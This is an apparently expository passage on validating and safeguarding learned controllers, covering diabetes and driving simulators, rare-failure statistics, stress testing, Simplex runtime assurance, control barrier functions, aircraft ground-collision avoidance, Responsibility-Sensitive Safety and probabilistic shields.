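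Researchers have also used the simulator to predict the outcome of a trial. In *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* (2020), Schiavon, Visentin and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of treatment with two long-acting insulins in 100 virtual patients. Glucose was between 70 and 140 mg/dL for 39.5% of the time with glargine and 38.9% with degludec under one dosing rule, and for 56.8% and 57.4% under another. The InRange trial that followed found that glargine was not worse than degludec by more than the trial's chosen margin. This agrees with the simulation, although the result is easy to predict when two drugs are similar.

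Changing the virtual patients can alter a result considerably. Schmitzer and colleagues tested the same AndroidAPS algorithm in the same scenario as Toffanin, but with a different virtual population and some different settings. The median time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL was 82% in one study and 93% in the other. In the study by Schmitzer and colleagues, it was 94% for adults and 74% for children, so the mix of ages may explain most of the difference. A percentage from a simulator therefore means little without a description of the virtual population.

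The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas was an early test of a neural-network insulin controller in people. Researchers at the University of Virginia trained the network to copy the doses of their existing predictive controller, which takes more computation. The protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), describes a randomised crossover trial, in which each participant uses both controllers in random order. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, 15 people took part, and those who began with the network used it for 18 hours before switching. The team published the results in 2024, according to Medical Xpress' *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* (2024). Glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original controller, and below 70 mg/dL 2.0% and 1.8% of the time, respectively. Nobody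 had a serious adverse event.

The trial shows that the copy performed much like the original over a short period. It compared two controllers in people, so it does not measure the simulator's accuracy. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same controller on virtual and real patients, with the same meals and for the same length of time, and publish the simulated prediction first.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* summarises a longer trial by Pryor and colleagues of another network copy, AIDANET. Six adults used it for a week in everyday life and their usual commercial systems for another week. Average glucose was 161 mg/dL with the network and 168 mg/dL with the usual systems. Without meal announcements, the network kept glucose in range 68% of the time. In recorded data, 99% of its small automatic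 doses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's. If it gives a dose every five minutes, about three a day differ by more than that, and the size of those differences matters more for safety than the 99% figure. The network never deviated when glucose was already below 70 mg/dL.

Both networks imitate controllers that people designed. *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming Added to Existing Control Algorithm*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as enrolling, is a crossover trial of a dosing component trained by trial and error. It will provide more evidence about rules that find their own strategy. Such a rule can exploit its simulator's mistakes, as can a planner that searches a learned world model, and testing the rule in the same simulator will not reveal those mistakes.

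### How much a clean set of runs can prove

The earlier formula for failure-free runs comes from setting $(1-p)^n$, the probability that $n$ independent runs all pass when the failure rate is $p$, equal to 5% for 95% confidence. The resulting limit is close to $3/n$:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 300 virtual subjects pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The limit is 3% for the 100 children alone and 18%, using the exact formula, for the 15 people in the neural-network trial. Showing that failures occur in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. The computer used by Schmitzer and colleagues simulated 30 patients for two days in 15 minutes. At that rate, three million such runs would take almost three years, though a cluster could finish them in days.

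The runs also have to be independent. Simulating the same 300 subjects for 10,000 days each gives three million runs but only 300 different subjects. A controller might fail for anyone with a trait that one person in 200 has. There is a 22% chance that none of 300 randomly drawn subjects has the trait, in which case simulating more days will not reveal the failure. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a learned controller on only 20 virtual patients, and a random sample of that size has a 90% chance of including no one with the trait.

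Even with perfect sampling, the limit of $3/n$ applies only to the simulator's distribution of patients, meals and faults. If the simulator does not model exercise, three million runs without a failure give no limit on the rate of failures that exercise causes.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Random runs spend most of their time on uneventful days or empty roads. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, searches for failures directly. A search program controls everything in the simulation except the controller under test, such as sensor errors or the movements of other aircraft. Let $x_t$ be the disturbance it chooses at step $t$, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ the probability of that disturbance in state $s_t$. The program looks for

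$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{such that the run ends in a failure.}$$

The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the solution is the most likely way for the system to fail. Without this term, the program might report a crash too improbable to be useful, such as one where six pedestrians jump in front of the car at once. The search usually works by trial and error. The program loses points for improbable disturbances and for runs that end without a failure, but it loses fewer if the run came close to one, which guides the search towards real failures.

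The ranking depends on accurate probabilities. In the diabetes simulator, 2.2% of sensor readings are more than 30 mg/dL too high. If errors were independent, three such readings in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 94,000. But a badly calibrated sensor stays wrong. If each high reading had an 80% chance of leading to another (an invented figure), the probability would be 1.4%, over 1,000 times higher. A search that assumed independence would therefore treat a common failure as extremely rare.

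Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failures for engineers to fix. It does not estimate how often the controller fails, and the controller may still be able to fail even if the search finds no failures.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Importance sampling does estimate a rate. Testers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then correct for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of conditions $x$ and $q(x)$ their probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from $n$ runs is

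$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The weight of a run is its real-world probability divided by its probability in the simulation. Suppose a sensor fault occurs on one day in 10,000, and testers include it in half of 1,000 simulated days. Each day with the fault has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. If 200 of the 500 faulty days end in dangerously low glucose and no other day does, the estimated rate is $200 \times 0.0002/1{,}000$, or one day in 25,000. The standard error is about 6% of the estimate. Ordinary random simulation would need over six million days to be as precise. Researchers use similar weights on patient records, which a later section covers.

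This gain applies only to failures that the testers thought of. Each day without the fault has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among those days would have added 0.2 percentage points, 50 times the whole estimate. Seeing no failures in 500 such days rules out only failure rates above 0.6%. The small standard error doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because no such failure appeared in the sample. The weights can also be wrong. If the fault really occurs on one day in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate.

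Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to driving in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and weighted the results according to how often such manoeuvres occur in data on ordinary driving. They removed long uneventful stretches from the training data because the simulated drivers learn very little from them. They then tested a real automated car on two tracks, with the simulated traffic fed into its software. The method made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster, which would reduce the 275 million test miles mentioned at the start to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the accuracy of the result would depend on the data on human driving, in which the manoeuvres that cause fatal crashes are very rare.

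### From simulated traffic to the road

Running the same tests in simulation and on a real car shows how far simulated results carry over. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a car running the Apollo driving software and a dummy pedestrian on a track in California. They found that 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. They ran few tests and deliberately included cases close to failure, so a safe result in simulation is probably wrong much less often in ordinary traffic. In *Mind the Gap!* (2022), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small physical car with a detailed digital copy and also found that only some test results carried over. Both experiments predate today's photorealistic simulators, which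 should make simulated camera images more like real ones but don't necessarily make simulated pedestrians behave more realistically.

The size of this gap limits what simulation can prove. Let $g$ be the probability that a run passes in simulation but the matching real run fails. Then

$$P_{\text{real failure}} \le P_{\text{simulated failure}} + g.$$

Three million clean simulated runs make the first term on the right tiny, but they do not reduce $g$. If developers run 300 matched pairs and find no such disagreement, $g$ could still be 1%. If all 300 real runs were clean, those runs alone would give the same limit without any simulator. To claim less than 1%, developers need another reason to believe that $g$ is small, such as well-tested physics for the brakes. They seldom have an equally good reason to trust a simulation of how a pedestrian will react or how a patient's insulin sensitivity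 will change overnight. Simulation gives more reliable evidence when it finds a failure, because engineers can repeat that case on a track and see whether the failure is real.

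## Overriding unsafe commands in vehicles, aircraft and machines

Proof and simulation leave some failures undiscovered, so many machines also run a safety filter in operation.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues introduced the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on running machines. At every step, a switching rule chooses between a learned controller and a simpler backup.

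The switching rule relies on a recoverable set $R$, a part of the safety envelope that the backup controller never leaves after starting inside it. If $\hat f(x,u)$ is the next state that the checking model predicts, the rule is

$$u_{\text{actual}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{learned}} & \text{if } \hat f(x,u_{\text{learned}}) \in R \\ u_{\text{backup}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A system that starts in $R$ stays there, because every learned command that passes the test leads to a state in $R$, and so does every backup command. Engineers have to verify the backup controller, the switching rule and the set $R$, but not the learned controller. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues give a machine-checked version of this argument for drones, and it holds for any learned controller.

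*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the backup controller doesn't have to do the learned controller's job. A delivery drone's backup might only be able to land the drone, which makes the backup much easier to verify.

### A braking envelope

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and makes a decision every 0.5 seconds. It can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs $20^2/(2\times 6) = 33.3$ metres to stop. The backup controller brakes fully, so a state at speed $v$ is recoverable if the gap is at least $v^2/12$ metres. The filter applies this test to the state that each proposed command would lead to.

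| Gap now | Proposed for the next 0.5 s | Gap afterwards | Needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Hold speed | 40 m | 33.3 m | Allow |
| 40 m | Hold speed | 30 m | 33.3 m | Refuse and brake |
| 48 m | Hold speed | 38 m | 33.3 m | Allow |
| 48 m | Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 37.6 m | 38.5 m | Refuse and brake |

When the filter rejects the command 40 metres from the obstacle, the car stops 6.7 metres short of it. The car can safely hold its speed for another step only if it is at least 43.3 metres away.

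The calculation has to include every delay. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and the model omits this, the filter will let the car hold its speed when the obstacle is 43.4 metres away. Half a second later the car has 33.4 metres left but needs 39.3 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

The time between checks matters in the same way. When one drone follows another, the gap must cover the distance the follower closes before the next check and while braking. If it closes at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and checks every 0.5 seconds, it needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres on top of the minimum separation. The formula printed by Slagel and colleagues gives only 9.4 metres, and even less when checks are less frequent. This is probably a misprint, since the theorem would be false with that formula, but an engineer who copied it would build a filter that switches too late.

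A filter can also switch too late if it predicts where the learned controller will take the car and switches only when the prediction shows a crash. If it looks 1.5 seconds ahead, it predicts no crash until the gap is 30 metres, when the car can no longer stop. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show that no fixed look-ahead time prevents this for all systems. They easily found simulated driving and flying scenarios in which such filters allowed a violation. The filter has to check instead whether the backup could still recover after the next command.

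That test can also be stricter than necessary. If the lane next to the obstacle is empty, a learned controller could steer around the obstacle from 40 metres away, but the filter blocks this because its backup can only brake. Miller and colleagues therefore trained a switching rule by trial and error, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than existing methods did, though a conventional filter used it more in two of the five scenario types. Their safety theorem covers the best possible switching rule, which training may not find, so a learned switching rule needs its own check.

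### Predicting the backup manoeuvre

A formula can describe the recoverable set for a car facing a wall, but not for an aircraft among mountains. The filter can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state the proposed command would lead to. It passes the command if the manoeuvre stays safe and ends in a state where the machine can remain safe indefinitely, such as parked for a car or circling clear of obstacles for an aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method adapts easily to new surroundings, because engineers update the simulation instead of recalculating the set. However, predictions become less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

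*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses prediction to remove the need for a verified backup controller. At each step:

1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller, which can also be a neural network, adds a sequence of commands that should bring the system to lasting safety.
3. A decision module checks the whole plan in the model. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one.
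4. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If a new plan is unsafe or arrives late, the system continues with the old one, which has already passed the check. The proof requires an accurate model, a correct decision module and a safe plan at the start, but places no conditions on the two controllers.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the new filter on simulated F-16s that started at points around a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The backup used neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system in which Bak and Tran found collisions. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while the filter, set to a limit of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. Because the filter can let aircraft come almost as close as the limit allows, engineers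 have to include any allowance for wind or model error in the limit.

Computing time is also a problem. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. Simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the controllers issued a new command every two seconds. Real aircraft would need faster code or several processors. For seven simple robots, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds, even with disturbances included.

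### Control barrier functions

Switching to full braking is abrupt. A filter based on a control barrier function intervenes gradually. Let $h(x)$ be a safety margin that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. For the car with gap $d$ and speed $v$, this is $h = d - v^2/12$. The filter requires

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of the margin and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designers choose. A large margin may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate falls to zero as the margin does, so the margin never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's:

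$$u_{\text{actual}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{learned}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does for many machines, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

For the car, the margin changes at the rate $-v(1+u/6)$, where $u$ is the acceleration, so the condition becomes $u \le 6(\alpha h/v - 1)$. The table shows what the two kinds of filter do at 20 m/s when the learned controller commands a constant speed.

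| Gap | Margin | Switching filter | Barrier, α = 2 per second | Barrier, α = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 16.7 m | Hold speed | Hold speed | Brake at 1 m/s² |
| 45 m | 11.7 m | Hold speed | Hold speed | Brake at 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | Brake at 6 m/s² | Brake at 2 m/s² | Brake at 4 m/s² |
| 35 m | 1.7 m | Brake at 6 m/s² | Brake at 5 m/s² | Brake at 5.5 m/s² |

A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. A large $\alpha$ can make it intervene too late, because the mathematics assumes continuous updates but the car decides only every half-second. With $\alpha = 4$, the filter lets the car keep its speed with 38.3 metres left. By the next decision only 28.3 metres remain, which is 5 metres less than it needs.

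Finding a suitable margin is the hard part. The gap alone is not suitable, because braking doesn't immediately change the rate at which the gap closes. The margin must also leave at least one permitted command that the brakes or motors can deliver. The car's margin meets this requirement because full braking always satisfies the condition.

Engineers can also use such a margin to derive the switching rule of a Simplex system. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* does this for neural networks that control simulated microgrids (small local power grids). On average, the backup took over only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. This keeps the learned controller in control for as long as possible, but leaves little time to spare if a delay occurs that the model doesn't include.

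### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a whole plan instead of relying on a fixed backup manoeuvre. At each step it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0-u_{\text{learned}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad x_{k+1}=\hat f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k \text{ is safe},\quad x_N\in R_{\text{end}}.$$

The plan has to stay safe for $N$ steps and end in $R_{\text{end}}$, a small set of states where it is easy to stay safe, such as standing still off the road. The system carries out only the first command and then plans again. If the solver doesn't find a new plan in time, the system follows the rest of the last one.

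If the lane next to the obstacle is empty, this filter could let the car hold its speed at 40 metres, because it can find a plan that steers around the obstacle and stops later. But it must solve a large optimisation problem at every step, and its model must predict steering as well as braking.

| Design | What engineers prepare | Computation at each step | Backup quality needed | Effect of model errors |
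|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching at a stored boundary | A recoverable set | Very little | Must keep the system in the set from every state in it | The set may include states that are not recoverable |
| Predicted backup manoeuvre | A manoeuvre and safe end states | One simulation, or a reachable set if there are disturbances | A weak manoeuvre causes earlier interventions | Grow with the length of the manoeuvre |
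| Control barrier function | A margin that the machine can always enforce | A small optimisation | None in theory, but useful if the optimisation has no solution | Distort the predicted rate of change |
| Predictive filter | A model and safe end states | A large optimisation | The last plan serves as the backup | Grow with the length of the plan |

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex architecture, the learned controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. That is safe, but a brief error can end the mission. If the filter instead returns control to the learned controller as soon as a command passes the test, the system can chatter, or switch rapidly between the two controllers.

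Suppose the car's filter starts braking at 40 metres while the learned controller keeps proposing to hold the current speed. After 1.5 seconds of full braking, the car is travelling at 11 m/s with 16.75 metres left. Holding that speed for another half-second would leave 11.25 metres, and stopping takes 10.1, so the filter releases the brakes. At the next decision it applies them fully again. The car stays safe, but the ride is unpleasant and the brakes wear faster.

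The usual remedy is to require a larger safety margin for returning control to the learned controller than for letting it keep control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) does this for a simulated rover. At top speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres, and it returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Another option is to simulate the learned controller for several steps and return control only if it would not trigger another takeover during those steps.

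### Learned controllers behind a filter

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, put neural networks behind a Simplex filter on two real machines. The first machine balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. An index measures how close the pendulum is to falling beyond recovery. A backup controller takes over from the network when the index reaches 1 and returns control when it falls to 0.1. In one test the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup recovered it.

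The network had to deliver each command within 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds, so the filter also has to switch when a command is late. To save time, the researchers tested the current state instead of predicting the next one. This leaves a gap in the safety argument, because one bad command could push the pendulum into an unrecoverable state before the next test. They relied on a cautious estimate of the recoverable set and saw no such failure.

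The second machine is a rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor, using a laser scanner to measure distances. As obstacles get closer, the filter limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it until a person intervenes. In a normal run, the filter never had to stop the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the filter triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, and the rover still reached the end without a collision or a safety stop. These tests show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but there were too few to estimate how often the filter would intervene or fail. The network and the filter also use the same laser scanner, so a scanner error could affect both.

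In simulations by Phan and colleagues, the backup took over in 456 of a rover's 10,000 runs (4.6%). Each time, the network kept proposing commands, which the rover did not carry out, and a simulator calculated what each would have done. The network learned from these results, with a large penalty for any command that the filter would refuse. In 1,000 test runs without a filter, this training reduced the number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8, and raised the number in which it reached its target from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller if the obstacles were elsewhere.

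How a network is trained with a filter affects whether it proposes safe commands on its own. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum. Whenever a network proposed an unrecoverable command, the filter replaced it, and the network learned only from the replacement. This kept the training runs safe, but the networks came to depend on the filter. When the researchers removed it, the networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks that were also penalized for the refused command completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing an unrecoverable command.

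This is probably because the first group never encountered the consequences of its mistakes. A machine with such a network can look safe as long as the filter works. Developers should therefore record the commands the network proposes as well as those the machine carries out, and treat a rise in the number of commands the filter rejects as a fault.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rescued the unconscious F-16 student pilot described at the start. Because it supervises human pilots, its years of service are evidence about filters but not about learned controllers. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and starts that manoeuvre when the path comes within a buffer of the terrain in its digital map.

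The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still work, so the system has 1.5 seconds in which to act. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling and at very low speeds.

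Before Auto GCAS entered service, a test team completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. For comparison, the US Air Force had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which an F-16 hit the ground while under control, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

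The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from such accidents. The saves alone cannot confirm that figure, because even if the system had succeeded in all of 12 emergencies, its true success rate could be as low as 78% (at 95% confidence). A count of saves also omits any emergencies in which the system failed to act.

Some of the pilots counted as saved might also have recovered without the system. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 that did not have it. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that the aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before the pilot woke to a colleague's radio calls and pulled up.

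A month later, Taiwan lost another F-16 without Auto GCAS during a night flight over the sea. The pilot had reported a fault in the mission computer that hid the aircraft's altitude and flight path, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. Auto GCAS might not have prevented the accident. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system relies on data from the same computer and would not work if that computer failed. A computer fault can therefore disable the filter when the pilot most needs it.

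### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety on the road

Unlike mapped terrain, other drivers can brake or turn at any moment. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines a safety envelope for roads by assuming limits on what other drivers might reasonably do.

Its best-known rule sets the minimum gap to the car ahead. The rear car has speed $v_r$. In the worst case it accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$. The front car has speed $v_f$ and brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The gap must be at least

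$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must begin braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Other rules cover sideways distances, right of way and places where a parked car might hide a pedestrian.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car responds after 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the minimum gap is 15.6 metres. If it can brake at 8 m/s², the gap rises to 23.9 metres. If it might stop dead, for example by hitting a stalled lorry, the gap must be 48.9 metres, about three times the gap under the first assumption.

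In the model, no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules and the assumed limits hold. A car can still crash if it is the only one following the rules, but by the RSS definition it will not be to blame. If a driver cuts in 10 metres ahead at the same speed and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the front car stops after 25 metres, which leaves the car behind 35 metres in which to stop. The car behind needs 43.3 metres, even if it holds its speed during the response time, so it hits the front car. To rule out this crash, it would have to slow down whenever a neighbouring car was in a position to cut in, which would make it almost impossible to drive in heavy traffic.

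The limits also have to be right for the road and the weather. Wide limits make the car leave large gaps, which other drivers fill, so it keeps dropping back, while narrow limits leave out some real behaviour. With a limit of 8 m/s², the rule treats braking at 7.9 m/s² as possible at any moment and braking at 8.1 m/s² as impossible, although the harder braking is only slightly rarer in traffic.

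## Blocking actions when outcomes are uncertain

A shield can account for how likely each outcome is, unlike the fixed limits in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Classical shields ignore these probabilities, but later designs use them.

### Working backwards from harm

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, treat a classical shield as the solution to a game. The controller picks an action, and the environment then picks any next state that the action can lead to. A program finds the states from which the controller can always avoid harm:

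1. Mark every unsafe state as lost.
2. In each other state, cross out any action that could lead to a lost state.
3. Mark a state as lost if it has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In each remaining state, the shield allows the actions that the program did not cross out.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall along a road divided into cells. At each step it changes its speed by at most one, up to a maximum of 3, and then moves that many cells. The first pass marks the states in which every action hits the wall immediately, which are speed 2 with no free cells ahead and speed 3 with none or one. The second pass adds speed 3 with two free cells, because even braking leaves the car at speed 2 with no free cells. The third pass finds nothing new, so at speed 3 the car needs at least three free cells. If it has five, the shield blocks staying at speed 3, which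 would leave only two, and allows braking.

The shield is safe because every remaining state has an allowed action, and allowed actions lead only to remaining states. It is also as permissive as a safe shield can be, because any blocked action might lead to a state where the controller can no longer rule out harm, so no rule that is certain to avoid harm would take it.

Some conditions apply to how a value changes, such as the limit Jia and colleagues set on jumps between consecutive vasopressor doses. A shield that enforces this limit has to store the previous dose. Cano and colleagues prove that a condition on the $k$-th rate of change (speed is the first, acceleration the second) can require the shield to store the last $k$ states.

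### Risk thresholds for single actions

This method fails when every action carries a small risk. In the insulin pump model from the first section, even the standard dose has a 1% chance of leading to low glucose, so the program blocks both doses, leaving no allowed action. Designers can instead allow only the actions with the lowest achievable risk, but this is still very strict. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tests such a shield on an agent crossing a slippery 15-cell grid with a pit. Without a shield, the agent fell into the pit in 12.5% of runs. The shield prevented every fall but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

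A more practical shield accepts some risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of harm from state $s'$ onwards. The shield allows $a$ if this risk is no higher than a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

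Actions that each pass a risk check can together exceed the risk limit. Suppose the pump's shield allows any dose that keeps the chance of low glucose over the next eight hours at or below 12%, assuming standard doses afterwards. One raised dose carries a risk of 11.5%, so it passes. If the patient is still stable an hour later, the calculated risk of another raised dose is again 11.5%, so that dose passes too. A rule that gives a raised dose every hour passes every check, but its patients have a 33.7% chance of low glucose within eight hours.

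The shield allows this because its calculation leaves out the risk already taken, which designers do to keep the calculation manageable. How far ahead the shield calculates risk also affects safety and reward. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a threshold of 5% and a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of runs were unsafe, as many as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no runs were unsafe, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

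### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A classical shield can guarantee safety without interfering with any safe decision rule. Heck and colleagues prove that this is not always possible when the specification allows some probability of harm. For every limit on that probability above 0 and below 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe rule alone.

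Suppose a delivery robot is equally likely to enter a left or a right corridor. In each, it can wait, which is safe, or take a shortcut that always ends in a collision. The specification allows a collision probability of at most 0.5, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Left corridor | Right corridor | Collision probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0 | Yes |
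| Shortcut | Wait | 0.5 | Yes |
| Wait | Shortcut | 0.5 | Yes |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 1 | No |

The robot enters the left corridor and its rule proposes the shortcut. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with a rule that takes only the left shortcut, even though that rule is within the limit. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the right shortcut, because a rule that takes both would exceed the limit. But then it interferes with a rule that takes only the right shortcut, which is also within the limit.

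The total risk depends on what the rule would do in both corridors, but each run gives the shield information about only one. The proof applies to shields that have to work with any rule without examining it. If developers can list what a finished rule does in every state of the model, they can calculate its total risk directly, but they can't do this while the rule is still learning.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and incremental shields

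Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the rule makes the safest possible choices everywhere outside the current run. It adds up the extra risk taken so far and allows a choice if

$$\sum_k \Pr(\text{reaching step }k)\,\bigl[\text{risk}(s_k,a_k)-V(s_k)\bigr]\le \lambda - V(s_0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the overall limit and $V(s_0)$ is the lowest achievable risk from the start. The left shortcut adds $0.5\times(1-0)=0.5$, which is just within the limit, and so does the right one. The shield therefore allows both. An optimistic shield never interferes with a safe rule, but it can let an unsafe one through.

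A pessimistic shield checks each action by assuming the most dangerous choices everywhere else. In the left corridor, it assumes that the robot would have crashed in the right corridor, which uses up the whole limit, so it blocks the shortcut. It does the same in the right corridor. This guarantees that the limit is met but blocks many safe rules.

An incremental shield begins by allowing only the safest actions. It then checks other choices one at a time, for example from a log of past runs, and adds each one only if the most dangerous rule it would then allow still meets the limit. It therefore adds whichever of the left and right shortcuts comes first in the log and rejects the other. With enough data, the shield approaches a point where allowing any more rules would make it unsafe.

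The shield can also grow while the agent is running. It blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it and can allow it only from the next run. If it added choices immediately, it would accept the left shortcut in a run on the left and the right shortcut in a run on the right, so a rule that takes both would always crash.

In the table, the power-management agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out, and the grid agent chooses its moves at random. "Harm" is the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

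| Shield | Power management (limit 5%): harm | Choices allowed | Slippery grid (limit 20%): harm | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | all | 73.3% | all |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Threshold for each action | 47.9% | about 100% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Optimistic | 16.1% | about 100% | 72.9% | about 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 76.7% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Incremental, from a log | 5.0% | 84.8% | 20.0% | 21.5% |
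| Incremental, while running | 4.7% | 83.9% | 19.9% | 19.0% |

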